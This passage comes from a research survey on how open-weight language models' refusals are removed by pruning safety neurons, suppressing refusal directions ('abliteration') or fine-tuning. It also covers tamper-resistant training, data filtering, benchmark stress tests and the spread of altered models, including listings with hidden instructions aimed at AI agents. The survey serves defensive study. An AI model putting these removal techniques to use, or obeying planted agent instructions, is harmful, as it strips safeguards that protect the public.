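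Gao and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their method, NeuronGuard, trains a model to refuse both with and without the located neurons, and to give similar outputs in both cases. Refusal training alone left attack success at 71% on Llama 3.1 8B, while the full method lowered it to 4%. The two groups' findings may differ partly because they trained different amounts of the model. Gao and colleagues used a low-rank addition, whereas Xie and colleagues changed about three quarters of the weights.

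The simple account of redundancy also does not fully explain NeuronGuard's success. When Gao and colleagues kept the training with neurons switched off but dropped the requirement for similar outputs, attacks succeeded 78% of the time, slightly more often than with refusal training alone. Switching off neurons was apparently not enough to make the rest of the network take over refusal.

The two groups also differ on whether one search for safety neurons is enough. NeuronGuard repeats the search every 200 training steps, and attack success rose from 4% to 29% when Gao and colleagues used a single initial search instead. Yu and colleagues had already found that the set of safety neurons drifts during training. Xie and colleagues search only once, so dropout may serve the same purpose as NeuronGuard's repeated searches.

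A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses many ordinary requests too. When Xie and colleagues switched off 1,000 neurons during training instead of 8,000, the resulting Qwen model answered none of the harmful requests after pruning, but it answered only 32.5% of ordinary ones.

#### Attacks outside the training

Xie and colleagues then tested attacks that selected neurons in two ways not used in the main tests, one based on gradients and the other on weight and activation sizes. On Llama 3.2 3B, these attacks succeeded 305 and 303 times out of 313 against the original model, but only 15 and 9 times against the defended one. SafeNeuron gave no real protection, with 304 and 303 successes. The new defence produced similar gains on Qwen 2.5 7B, but the Llama result is the cleaner test because Xie and colleagues used results from these same attacks to justify switching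 off 8,000 neurons in the Qwen model.

Suppressing a refusal direction was a much harder test. With that direction suppressed, the original Qwen 2.5 7B answered 299 of the harmful requests and the defended version answered 289. On Llama 3.2 3B, the number fell from 133 to 17. The Qwen result makes sense if the additional neurons still add to the same direction, since suppressing it removes all their contributions at once. The Llama model apparently changed in some further way, though it was also less vulnerable to begin with.

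Xie and colleagues considered an attacker who repeats the attribution on the defended model. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 38 harmful requests after one further round of searching and pruning, and 39 after a second. In a separate test, they removed the highest-scoring neurons until refusal weakened to a fixed level, which took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the defended one. By the measure Wei and colleagues suggested, refusal had become about 44 times less concentrated, but 8,004 neurons is still only about 1.5% of the model's feed-forward neurons.

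Ying and colleagues pruned a defended Llama 3.2 1B more and more heavily. Attack success stayed below 6% at every stage. The model lost its ability to write before it started complying, and once they had removed 10% of the ranked units, a judge model marked every reply as meaningless.

The largest gap in these experiments is that the teams of Xie, Gao and Ying did not fine-tune their defended models to comply. Ying and colleagues explicitly exclude retraining from the attacks they consider. Wei and colleagues raised attack success on Llama 2 to 91% by fine-tuning it on only 50 ordinary examples. A model that resists pruning may still be easy to fine-tune, and a person with the weights can choose either method.

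The defence also depends on how well the original model refuses. LLaVA 1.5 7B, which accepts images, complied with 283 of 313 requests involving unsafe images before any pruning. Distributed safety alignment lowered this to 182, but pruning then raised it to 231, close to the 243 for the original model after pruning.

### Making the refusal direction harder to suppress

Training a model on longer refusals may protect it against "abliteration", a common name for removing a refusal direction. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal. They trained three small chat models on 5,711 ordinary examples and 4,289 longer refusals, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason.

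After one direction was suppressed, the original models refused 14% to 21% of harmful requests. The retrained models still refused 91% to 97%, even though the researchers searched each one for a new refusal direction. Suppression also did more damage to the retrained models' other abilities. In the retrained Llama 2 7B, the share of coherent replies fell from 100% to 89%, and a knowledge score fell from 46.4 to 41.8. The original model stayed fully coherent and lost less than a point on the knowledge test. Retraining seems to have entangled refusal more with other abilities, so that removing it harms them more. Some of the apparent refusals could also be incoherent replies, since the judge model only classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

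Other defences are designed to mislead the search for the refusal direction. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) reuse neurons that normally do little, so that they add a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction when a request looks harmful. Someone who compares activations on harmful and harmless requests then finds mostly the decoy, and suppressing it leaves much of the real signal in place. On Llama 3 8B, this reduced the standard attack's success rate from 85% to 1.8%. The defence is weaker against an attacker who repeatedly finds and suppresses a direction. Attack success then reached 65% in the worst case, compared with 58% for the best training-based defence. Their threat model also excludes fine-tuning.

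In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random substitutes and adjusts the parts of the network that read them. After an attack, the refusal rate was higher with the defence than without it, by 2.16 points in Llama 3 8B and 14.70 points in Gemma 2 9B. Gemma also lost more utility, and the rate of harmful output was about the same with or without the defence, so the extra refusals did not clearly make the model safer.

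### Robustness and inspection

People who inspect a model use many of the same methods as people who attack it. If refusal is redundant, as with the two detectors in the earlier example, an inspector who removes one part could wrongly conclude that the part is irrelevant. When Xie and colleagues repeated their search after each round of pruning, different neurons in different layers had become important. An accurate map of refusal in such a model would have to include many combinations of parts.

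Decoys cause a more serious problem because they make the map wrong. An outside auditor who has only the released weights would estimate the refusal direction as an attacker would, and get the same misleading answer. The developer can compare the released model with the original. However, Muhamed and colleagues assume that attackers don't have the original, and each copy given to an auditor could leak.

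Wei and colleagues recommend integrating refusal more closely with other abilities so that nobody can easily remove refusal alone. However, this also makes it harder for developers to correct a model that refuses too many harmless medical questions. The better the defence resists small edits by attackers, the less likely a developer is to fix the problem with a small edit, and the correction may require retraining.

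However, making refusal harder to prune does not always make a model harder to inspect. Pruning works only if refusal depends on a small set of parts, while a probe needs a readable signal of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a developer could in principle spread refusal widely and leave the harm signal easy to read. NeuronGuard's repeated searches also depend on simple classifiers that distinguish harmful from harmless requests throughout training.

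Some evidence suggests that the harm signal can become less distinct. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Training on longer refusals reduced this distance from 112 to 75 in Llama 2 7B and from 101 to 80 in Qwen 2.5 3B, but hardly changed it in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A smaller distance does not necessarily make a probe less accurate, because accuracy also depends on how widely the activations vary within each group. Training the same probe before and after the defence and comparing its errors would test this directly.

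The right balance probably depends on who will run the model. A company that hosts a model can use probes, so it has good reason to keep the internal signals clear. A developer who publishes weights can't rely on probes, so it has more reason to accept a model that is harder to study. Much of the added difficulty would fall on outside researchers, who rely on open weights for most of this work.

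## Stress tests of tamper-resistant training and data filtering

Someone who downloads a model and can't prune away its refusals can still train it to comply. Developers of methods that spread refusal across the network have not yet reported testing them against such training, but researchers have designed two other kinds of defence to resist it. Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards survive later changes to the weights. Data filtering removes dangerous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it.

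### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

A model gives useful help with a harmful request only if it is willing to answer and knows the answer. Suppose willingness w and knowledge k each run from 0 to 1, and the help it gives is w × k. An ordinary chat model might have w = 0.02 and k = 0.8, which gives 0.016. Removing its refusals raises w to 1 and the help to 0.8. In a model with the same w but k = 0.05, removing refusals raises the help from 0.001 to only 0.05. Getting more help from that model requires teaching it the subject, which takes suitable material as well as computing power.

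Data filtering protects only against requests that depend on specialised knowledge. Almost any fluent model can write an insult, so filtering does little to stop it from writing hate speech.

Researchers often test for dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous details, but not the details themselves. Random guessing scores 25%. A low score does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge. "Unlearning" methods train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject, but the knowledge may remain in a form that a little fine-tuning can bring back.

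### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. It starts from a model that already has a safeguard, such as unlearning or refusal, and trains it in two nested loops. The inner loop fine-tunes the current model for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop measures how well the safeguard works after this simulated attack, and then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that it will work better next time. If θ stands for those weights and δ for the change that the attack makes to them, the outer loop minimises

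loss = λ × average of L_safe(θ + δ) + L_keep(θ)

L_safe is low when the safeguard survives the attack. L_keep is low when the unattacked model still handles ordinary text much as it did at the start. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Calculating the gradient of L_safe exactly would require tracing how every step of the simulated attack depends on the starting weights, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR therefore treats δ, the change the attack makes to the weights, as fixed. It computes the gradient at the attacked weights, θ + δ, and uses it to update θ.

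The choice of L_safe mattered a great deal. Earlier work had tried to maximise the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. They had more success maximising the attacked model's uncertainty about the next token of a dangerous text, and this uncertainty eventually held at every simulated step. For refusal they used a preference loss, which is low if the attacked model still favours a refusal over a harmful answer.

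The table gives their results for biosecurity on the chat version of Llama 3 8B. The last column is an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. RMU and LLMU are earlier unlearning methods.

| Version of the model | Other knowledge | Biosecurity questions before fine-tuning | Biosecurity questions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
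| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the three treated models scored about equally low. Fine-tuning restored most of the lost accuracy in two of them, so unlearning had probably hidden the knowledge without removing much of it. TAR kept accuracy fairly close to guessing, but it lowered accuracy on other knowledge by 12.6 points. A smaller λ reduced that drop to 4.8 points but raised accuracy after the attacks to 39.9%.

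TAR did much less to preserve refusal. After fine-tuning, the average attack success rate was 72.5% for the ordinary chat model and 63.9% for the TAR version. The TAR version's score on a ten-point conversation test had also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3. One likely reason for the weaker protection is that the model already has the knowledge the attacker wants, so fine-tuning only has to stop it from refusing.

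Resistance also depended on which attacks the inner loop had simulated. One kind of fine-tuning had broken an early version of TAR, raising biosecurity accuracy to 58.7%. Adding a short version of that attack to the inner loop lowered the figure to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but with an open-weight model they have to do so before release.

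### The durability critique

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) re-tested TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. It mostly tested each defence against the kinds of fine-tuning that its developers had claimed it could withstand. The co-authors included Boyi Wei, who had led the removal study on Llama 2, and Peter Henderson, who had helped to develop an earlier tamper-resistant method for small models.

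The stress test of RepNoise used the developers' model, code, data and settings, and changed only the order of the training examples, which the original test had kept fixed. In some settings, the worst of five random orders left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one. TAR had the same problem. The original paper had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third brought biosecurity accuracy back to about 45%. With five random orders for each attack, the best run of each one raised accuracy above 60%.

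An average success rate over attempts understates the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly and keep the best result. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A defence that stops 80% of attempts therefore fails 67% of the time against an attacker who makes five.

Other small changes also affected the results. Attacks were more consistent with standard training software than with the developers' own code. Much of TAR's protection seems to have come from a burst of very large gradients at the start of fine-tuning, which damaged the model. Some fairly ordinary training settings avoided the burst. Without any fine-tuning, the first public TAR model scored near 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked them in the model's normal chat format.

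They also found side effects that the original tests had missed. In a corrected version of the model, accuracy on school mathematics had fallen from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the model often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, 32.2% on SORRY-Bench, up from 22.2%. Training to protect one safeguard had therefore weakened another.

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of these points in an updated version of their paper. They traced the chat-format weakness to biology text that had got into the data for preserving ordinary abilities. They also found that a bug had made their test attacks present examples in the same orders as TAR's training. After fixing both problems, they report consistent resistance for 500 steps and variable resistance at 1,000, down from the 5,000 steps claimed as the upper limit in an earlier version.

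Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which changes a defence is meant to survive. They compare this to the rating of household safes, where one grade means that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with common tools. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, make a similar comparison to buildings, which engineers design to bear several times the expected load. They argue that tests should change weights and activations as well as prompts, since a model that behaves well under every tested prompt may still be easy to alter.

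### TamperBench

Defences continued to do better in their developers' own tests than in other people's. In their review, Casper and colleagues noted that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tried to settle such disagreements by giving every model the same tests.

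Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering. Eight are forms of fine-tuning, two of which use only harmless data, and the ninth perturbs the model's internal representations. For each model and each kind of tampering, they used an automatic search to try 40 settings. They then reported the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, scored here from 0 to 1.

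Without the limit on capability loss, one kind of fine-tuning cut Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, but the resulting model still scored as harmful.

Even with the limit, at least one kind of tampering raised every model's harm score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller trials on larger models, Qwen3 32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, so size alone offered no protection. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, though less so.

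After tampering, chat models in the Qwen3 family were generally less harmful than base models, while those in the Llama 3 family were slightly more harmful. The Llama chat and base models had similar refusal rates, but the chat models apparently did more harm because they wrote better answers. In terms of the earlier example, tampering had raised w in both versions, and the chat models were better at using k.

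#### How the defences ranked

The 21 models included five defended versions of the Llama 3 8B chat model that other groups had published. TAR did best on worst-case harm, lowering it by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that gap came from wrong answers, and some from answers in the wrong format. TAR's lower harm score may therefore partly reflect its lower capability. A defence called CRL, which trains a model to represent harmful and harmless text differently, helped against harmless fine-tuning but made no difference on average against deliberate attacks. ReFAT, which simulates removing refusal directions during training, was among the defences that did not help.

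Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, using the settings from the original papers. The table shows average harm after deliberate tampering.

| Defence | Harm after tampering | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | 0.79 on the Llama 3 8B chat model, against 0.85 undefended | No effect on the other two models |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended Llama 3 and Qwen3 chat models | No clear protection |
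| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or higher on the Llama models | MMLU-Pro fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

RSN-Tune is the most relevant of these to attribution because it builds on locating and strengthening safety neurons. Xie and colleagues had already found that strengthening such neurons does not protect a model from pruning. The new result suggests that it does little to protect against retraining either.

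This ranking has no clear winner. An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* named Triplet as the leading defence, but the final version does not. The defences did better against a deliberately weak attack, which trained the model briefly on mostly harmless data. Booster, with settings tuned by Hossain and colleagues, lowered Qwen3 8B's harm score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the score still reached at least 0.82 with every tuned defence. Such defences could therefore help somewhat against accidental damage, or on a hosting service that limits what customers can train on.

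TamperBench does not include the removal of located weights, so its results say nothing directly about that threat. It also leaves out data filtering.

### Retraining defences under targeted removal

TAR and similar methods are designed for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. But a pretrained model already has much harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to remove its refusals. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested defences against both threats in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

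Kuo and colleagues compared retraining and targeted removal of the refusal signal as attacks on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Among the defences they tested, SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability, and Vaccine trains a model to keep its internal representations steady under small disturbances. They also tested their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which has the same nested structure as TAR but simulates targeted removal in its inner loop. The figures are attack success rates.

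| Version of the model | After retraining | After targeted removal |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

TAR and ART each worked best against the attack it was designed to resist. ART lowered the success rate of targeted removal by 34 points but had no effect on retraining. TAR lowered the success rate of retraining by 26 points and of targeted removal by 16. Combining them gave the best result against retraining and almost the best against removal, but attacks still often succeeded. Vaccine lowered the success rate of both attacks by about 20 points, although it was designed to resist retraining.

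The removal figures are probably too high, because Kuo and colleagues searched over many edits and counted a request as answered if any of them worked. In a related experiment, the full search succeeded on 73% of requests against SEAM and 26% against TAR. A single edit chosen in advance succeeded on 58% against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, hardly more than with no attack. TAR was therefore a real obstacle to someone with one edited model, although it again made the model less capable. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the undefended one.

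*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) also argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, since people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal representations with much less effort. A defence that only makes a model unwilling to help with harmful requests has to block all these routes, which is one reason to consider limiting what the model knows.

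### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Some models were trained on ordinary data and others on data without certain biology texts. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

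The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biosecurity questions, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original biosecurity questions right, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored about the same as guessing.

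The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not give them the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. This supports the idea that defences added after training hide knowledge that filtering keeps out of the model.

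In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. The forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that they cost about $200 for a model of this size. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and think getting good training material would be harder. The WMDP questions and data cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous material. Nobody yet knows how much material an attacker would need, or how the number of steps changes with model size.

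#### Information supplied in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone provides it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of research papers, then gave the tested models each question with the abstract that contained its answer. The filtered models answered these questions well. Circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the answer supplied.

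How serious this is depends on what the model adds. If a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person can usually find it too, so the model may not help much. A model that can combine many sources and apply them to a practical problem would add more, but multiple-choice questions about a single abstract don't measure that ability.

#### Knowledge and willingness again

Filtering does not seem to work for behaviour in general. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic or other harmful text from pretraining data. After safety training, some of the resulting models resisted certain prompt attacks less well than models that had seen such text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which a model can learn from almost any text.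 If so, filtering can't replace refusal training and can only limit the harmful information a model can provide once its refusals are removed.

The experiments are also limited to one subject and to models that are much weaker than current open-weight ones and had no chat training. Adding deliberately false biology texts to the training data did not improve on filtering and often raised scores on the questions. The filters also removed many harmless documents, and standard tests might miss the effects of this.

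### Missing information and the speed of relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a developer cannot, in general, establish that a model is hard to retrain by showing that it contains no information about a subject. They measure information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity does not help you predict another.

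Their counterexample is a model with one weight, a, which multiplies an input x that is either 1 or −1. The correct answer is always x itself. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the correct answer. The attacker's loss is

L = ½ × (a − 1)²

At a = 0 the slope of this loss is −1, so one training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1. That step takes the model from no information to perfect accuracy, because the input already contained what it needed. Rosati and colleagues show that filtering can produce this situation, since training only on safe data can leave a at zero.

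A second argument is that rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing the information it contains. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a × b. Doubling a and halving b leaves every output, and so the information, the same. But a small training step changes the product a × b by an amount proportional to a² + b². This sum is 2 when a = b = 1 and about 16 when a = 4 and b = ¼, so the second model initially learns eight times as fast. A larger training step would have the same effect in this small example, but in a full network, rescaling can speed up some parts relative to others. Any guarantee based only on information therefore has to hold for the fastest-learning version that an attacker can reach.

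Rosati and colleagues then rescaled O'Brien and colleagues' models in a way that should leave the models' outputs unchanged, and fine-tuned them for 293 steps on biosecurity questions. The table shows the average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |
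| Unfiltered and rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model catch up with the unfiltered model on the questions it was trained on. A different rescaling made the unfiltered model look as resistant as the filtered one, although it had been trained on all the dangerous texts. Relearning speed alone therefore does not show how much a model had already learned.

The results do not quite support the paper's stronger claim, made at one point, that the original resistance was simply an artefact of how the weights were scaled. On new questions, which test knowledge better than questions the model has just practised, the rescaled filtered model still scored 6 points below the unfiltered one. With three runs and a standard deviation of 5 points, that gap could be real or due to chance. The theory also covers only plain gradient descent, and other training algorithms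 need their own analysis. In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues take the more moderate position that their result limits what anyone can certify from information alone and does not show filtering to be useless.

### Which defences have faced which attack

The table shows results for both targeted removal and retraining. It includes the defences from the previous section because their developers tested them almost entirely against targeted removal.

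| Defence | Targeted removal | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed safety alignment, Mask2Shield, NeuronGuard | Resist pruning well | No harmful retraining reported |
| Decoy directions | Resist the standard attack, less so repeated attacks | Outside the threat model |
| Strengthened safety neurons | Fail against pruning | A related method, RSN-Tune, fails |
| ReFAT | Trained to withstand it | Fails in TamperBench |
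| SEAM | Fails | Little effect |
| Vaccine | Partial | Partial, though a related method, T-Vaccine, largely fails in TamperBench |
| TAR | Partial, with a large loss of ability | Partial, with a large loss of ability |
| ART | Partial | No effect |
| TAR and ART together | Partial | Partial |
| Data filtering | Limits the knowledge available afterwards | Resists long fine-tuning, though the cause is disputed |

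Only Vaccine and TAR have clearly reduced the success of both attacks on the same model, and TAR also cost the model a good deal of ability. ReFAT and ART train models against removal, but neither protected them from retraining. The redundancy methods in the first row may have the same weakness, though they work differently and might do better. Fine-tuning the existing defended models would test this with fairly little compute.

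Data filtering is hard to compare with the other entries in the table because O'Brien and colleagues' models had no refusals to remove. A more realistic test would be to train a filtered model for ordinary chat and refusal, remove the refusals, and then measure how useful its answers to dangerous questions are. If the account of willingness and knowledge is right, the model should comply readily but get the specialised parts wrong.

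## Modified models in circulation and decisions about release

Anyone who wants a chat model without refusals can download one that somebody else has already altered. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open-weight models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). These made up well under 1% of the more than two million models on the platform.

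### What the tags leave out

Uploaders choose their own tags without having to provide evidence. "Abliterated" originally meant that someone had suppressed a refusal direction, but uploaders can also apply the word to models altered by fine-tuning or any other method. The count therefore can't show whether people outside research use attribution scores to choose which weights to change. They have little reason to use these scores, since cruder edits removed refusals from Llama 3.1 8B almost as completely.

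Tags are also poor evidence that a removal worked. One uploader claims that its altered model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests, but the uploader ran the tests itself. If it checked only for typical refusal phrases, gibberish replies would have counted as successes. A model with 1 billion parameters also adds as much to the count as one with several hundred billion, although the smaller model can help with very little.

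The number of distinct models is probably much lower than 6,500, because uploaders often publish the same altered model several times, compressed to different degrees for different computers. If each model appeared in five versions, 6,500 listings would represent 1,300 models. But the count omits altered models without these tags, models on other sites, and copies that people made but never uploaded.

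Some tagged files are posted to lure users into downloading malicious content. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes five such listings that security researchers at Malspark found. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. At least four of the five listings advertised models without refusals.

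Even a genuine, working model on the platform is not an instance of misuse, and neither is a download. The evidence of harm is firmer for image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse images of children. For text models, they cite variants fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, which are good evidence of their makers' intent but weaker evidence of how much harm followed.

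### What a hosting platform can enforce

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals may be able to do all three even if it was not designed for any of them. In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down an altered model whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered version of the same original model, available to users who accepted some conditions, and that other uploaders also advertised models for offensive security. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

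The pattern would make sense if the platform were judging models by their descriptions. Such a rule is easy to apply, but an uploader can satisfy it by renaming the model. Judging the models themselves is much harder. If the platform sent a few hundred harmful requests to every new upload and removed the models that complied, it would end up banning many base models, which are a standard research tool. Those models comply because they have had no refusal training, so compliance alone doesn't show that anyone removed a model's safety behaviours.

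Tracing where a model came from might help, but Casper and colleagues describe large gaps in the methods. Watermarks in the weights can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning. Comparing two models to see whether one descends from the other takes little computation, but mapping a whole platform would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day.

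Taking a listing down also leaves existing copies in place. Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious listings by 29 November 2026, but KIberblick found one of the files still available on a second service, with 173 downloads shown on its page. KIberblick identified the file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. Hash matching works well for exact copies but fails if someone changes even one weight, so it offers little help against people who regularly alter models.

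Takedowns could still hinder people who lack the skill to alter a model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is a different matter. The effect of takedowns depends on how many would-be attackers can use a capable model but can't modify it, and nobody seems to have measured that. The platform's incentives may also have changed when Nvidia, which publishes its own open-weight models, bought it.

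### GLM-5.3

The abilities that remain in an altered model limit how dangerous it can be. Most of the models in the experiments on refusal have 1 to 14 billion parameters and modest abilities. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters and is far more capable.

Researchers at Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). According to the table of their results in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders, succeeded in 56. If the attempts were independent, a difference of six is well within chance. In a second test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%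 of tasks and Claude Mythos Preview on 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored zero.

Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. When the researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals, it complied with every harmful request in a separate set. Vonk puts the cost of the removal at about $1,200.

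These figures suggest that removing refusals added less danger than it might seem. If a simple technique already works at least 64% of the time, an attacker who tries a few such techniques will usually succeed without changing the weights. Removal makes compliance more reliable and saves effort, which could matter for an automated attack that needs thousands of replies. Removal would matter more for a model whose refusals are hard to bypass with prompts.

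Anthropic competes with developers of open-weight models and sells access to closed ones, so it stands to gain if customers or lawmakers come to see open weights as dangerous. Outside testers support its account of GLM-5.3's abilities, though. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks and the model completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but "at least once" is a generous standard, and the model never completed the other ten.

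The test that compares GLM-5.3's safeguards with Claude's also compares two ways of releasing a model. Claude runs on company servers, where filters and account checks stay in place, while people who download GLM-5.3 can leave such protections out. The test fairly represents what an attacker faces, but it doesn't show how much better Claude's refusal training would work than GLM-5.3's if Anthropic published the weights.

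The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe. But a month is short, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no records with a provider, so investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

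### Arguments for open weights and unrestricted models

Attribution scores and activation experiments require access to a model's weights, so outsiders can use them to study refusal only when a developer publishes the weights. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. They also list wider access, flexible use and innovation among the benefits of open release, and warn that keeping some models closed could hinder science or concentrate power.

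Open weights also give users privacy and control. A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Vonk, who often argues for running models locally, points out that nobody can take such a model away, raise its price or quietly change it. Users have these benefits because the developer doesn't control downloaded copies, which also means the developer can't correct them.

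In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders want many of the same abilities. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued advanced tools should reach smaller security teams and developers of open-source software, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3. Trusted partners in Anthropic's restricted programme used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, which shows how large the defensive benefit can be. A company can therefore deliver some of this benefit without publishing weights, although small teams outside the programme get little from it directly.

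People have legitimate reasons to want a model without refusals, as distinct from wanting an open model. Safety training can make a model refuse many harmless requests, as with the chat version of Apertus. A malware analyst may send requests that look exactly like an attacker's. Researchers need compliant models to produce test material for filters and to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. A novelist or a nurse may simply find an unexplained refusal a nuisance.

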